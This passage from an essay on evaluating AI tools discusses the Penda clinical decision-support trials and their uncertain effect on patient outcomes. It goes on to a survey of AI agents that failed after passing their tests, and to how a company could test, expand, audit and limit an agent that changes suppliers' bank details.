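Penda's results changed a lot after the first month. At first, clinicians with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance, and they left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to about 20%, compared with 40% for colleagues who couldn't see the warnings.

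It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the AI. Penda aimed the coaching at clinicians who had the tool, and their visits were longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes versus 13.0. A third group with coaching and more time but no AI would have shown how much improving the human process could achieve. It might have achieved a lot, since an earlier system of fixed reminders, together with other quality work, had raised adherence to guidelines at Penda from about 40% to over 90% within a year.

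The error rates are uncertain. The physicians judged written records, and the tool encourages clinicians to write fuller notes. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance.

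A second trial focused on patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 randomly assigned clinicians. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

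Diagnoses and treatment plans were again better with the tool, but neither study showed better patient outcomes. The second trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more at clinics with weaker care.

The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, calls the tool safe. Reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to it. But the group that had the tool included 4,693 patients, so by the rule of three, it could still cause such an event in up to about 1 patient in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues caution that their trial couldn't establish equal safety for rare harms, and that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

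### Starting small and measuring again

An AI agent can pass its tests and still fail after release. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of 140 respondents. Among those whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. Respondents chose to take part and one failure was enough to count, so this isn't a failure rate for agents, but it does suggest that such tests often miss something.

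After a period in shadow mode, the bank-details company could let the agent change details for suppliers that receive small payments, and keep the week-long hold on first payments. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) recommend expanding what an agent may do only as evidence accumulates that people can detect and recover from its failures. They also argue that a test result applies to the whole configured system, including the model's permissions and the software around it. So the company needs to run the fake requests again if it updates the model or lets the agent handle larger payments.

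It should also repeat them on a schedule, perhaps after three months and after a year. Penda's tool looked weaker in the first month than it later proved to be. A company whose clerks review an agent's doubtful cases may instead see better results early on than later, if approval fatigue sets in.

### Who should measure, and what workers risk

The people who measure the baseline should have nothing to gain from the result. In the company, internal auditors could write the fake requests, keep the list and calculate the catch rates, while the team that wants the agent sees only the final figures. OpenAI, whose model runs the Penda tool, paid for the first Penda study and took part in the analysis. It had no role in the design or analysis of the second, though it gave Penda computing credits. A sceptical buyer can therefore rely on the second with fewer reservations. Its less impressive main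 result doesn't prove that the first was biased, since the two studies measured different things and neither found a significant benefit for patients.

Clerks have good reasons to hide how they work. If they admit that they skip the phone call, a manager may discipline them, and the company may use the figures to replace them with an agent. They will probably also make every call while an auditor is watching. The company could promise in writing, as airlines promise observed crews, not to penalize anyone for what the auditors see, except for theft and deliberate harm. It shouldn't promise that no jobs are at stake unless that is true. The auditors should also remove names before managers see any results.

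There is also a statistical reason not to judge individual clerks by their results. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, took about 100 seeded images per screener. That is enough for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for a person. In the last half-year of their data, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener had seen. If ten clerks share the company's 200 fake requests, each sees 20. Their combined score is useful for judging the process, but a clerk who missed 10 may have been given harder ones.

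### When no average is enough

Some deployments, such as illegal uses, should not go ahead however good the average looks. If the invented company could not survive losing an extra £2.4 million, the agent's lower average cost does not justify deploying it until a hold or a cap makes that loss impossible.

The same applies when nobody would notice a failure in time to undo it. An agent that changes bank details and releases large payments within the same minute gives a supplier no time to object. A good catch rate doesn't make up for that, because someone else has to notice the frauds the agent misses.

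The average also doesn't show who bears the loss. The £40,000 per fraud is the company's cost, but a small supplier whose payment goes to a criminal may be unable to pay its own staff that month, and the supplier had no say in whether the company used an agent. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent need notice, a way to contest what it did, and a remedy. The company can provide these by writing to the old address whenever a supplier's details change, giving suppliers a phone number that a person answers, and paying them promptly out of its own money when a fraud succeeds. If the company isn't willing to do these things, it shouldn't let the agent change the details, even if the agent misses half as many frauds as the clerks.
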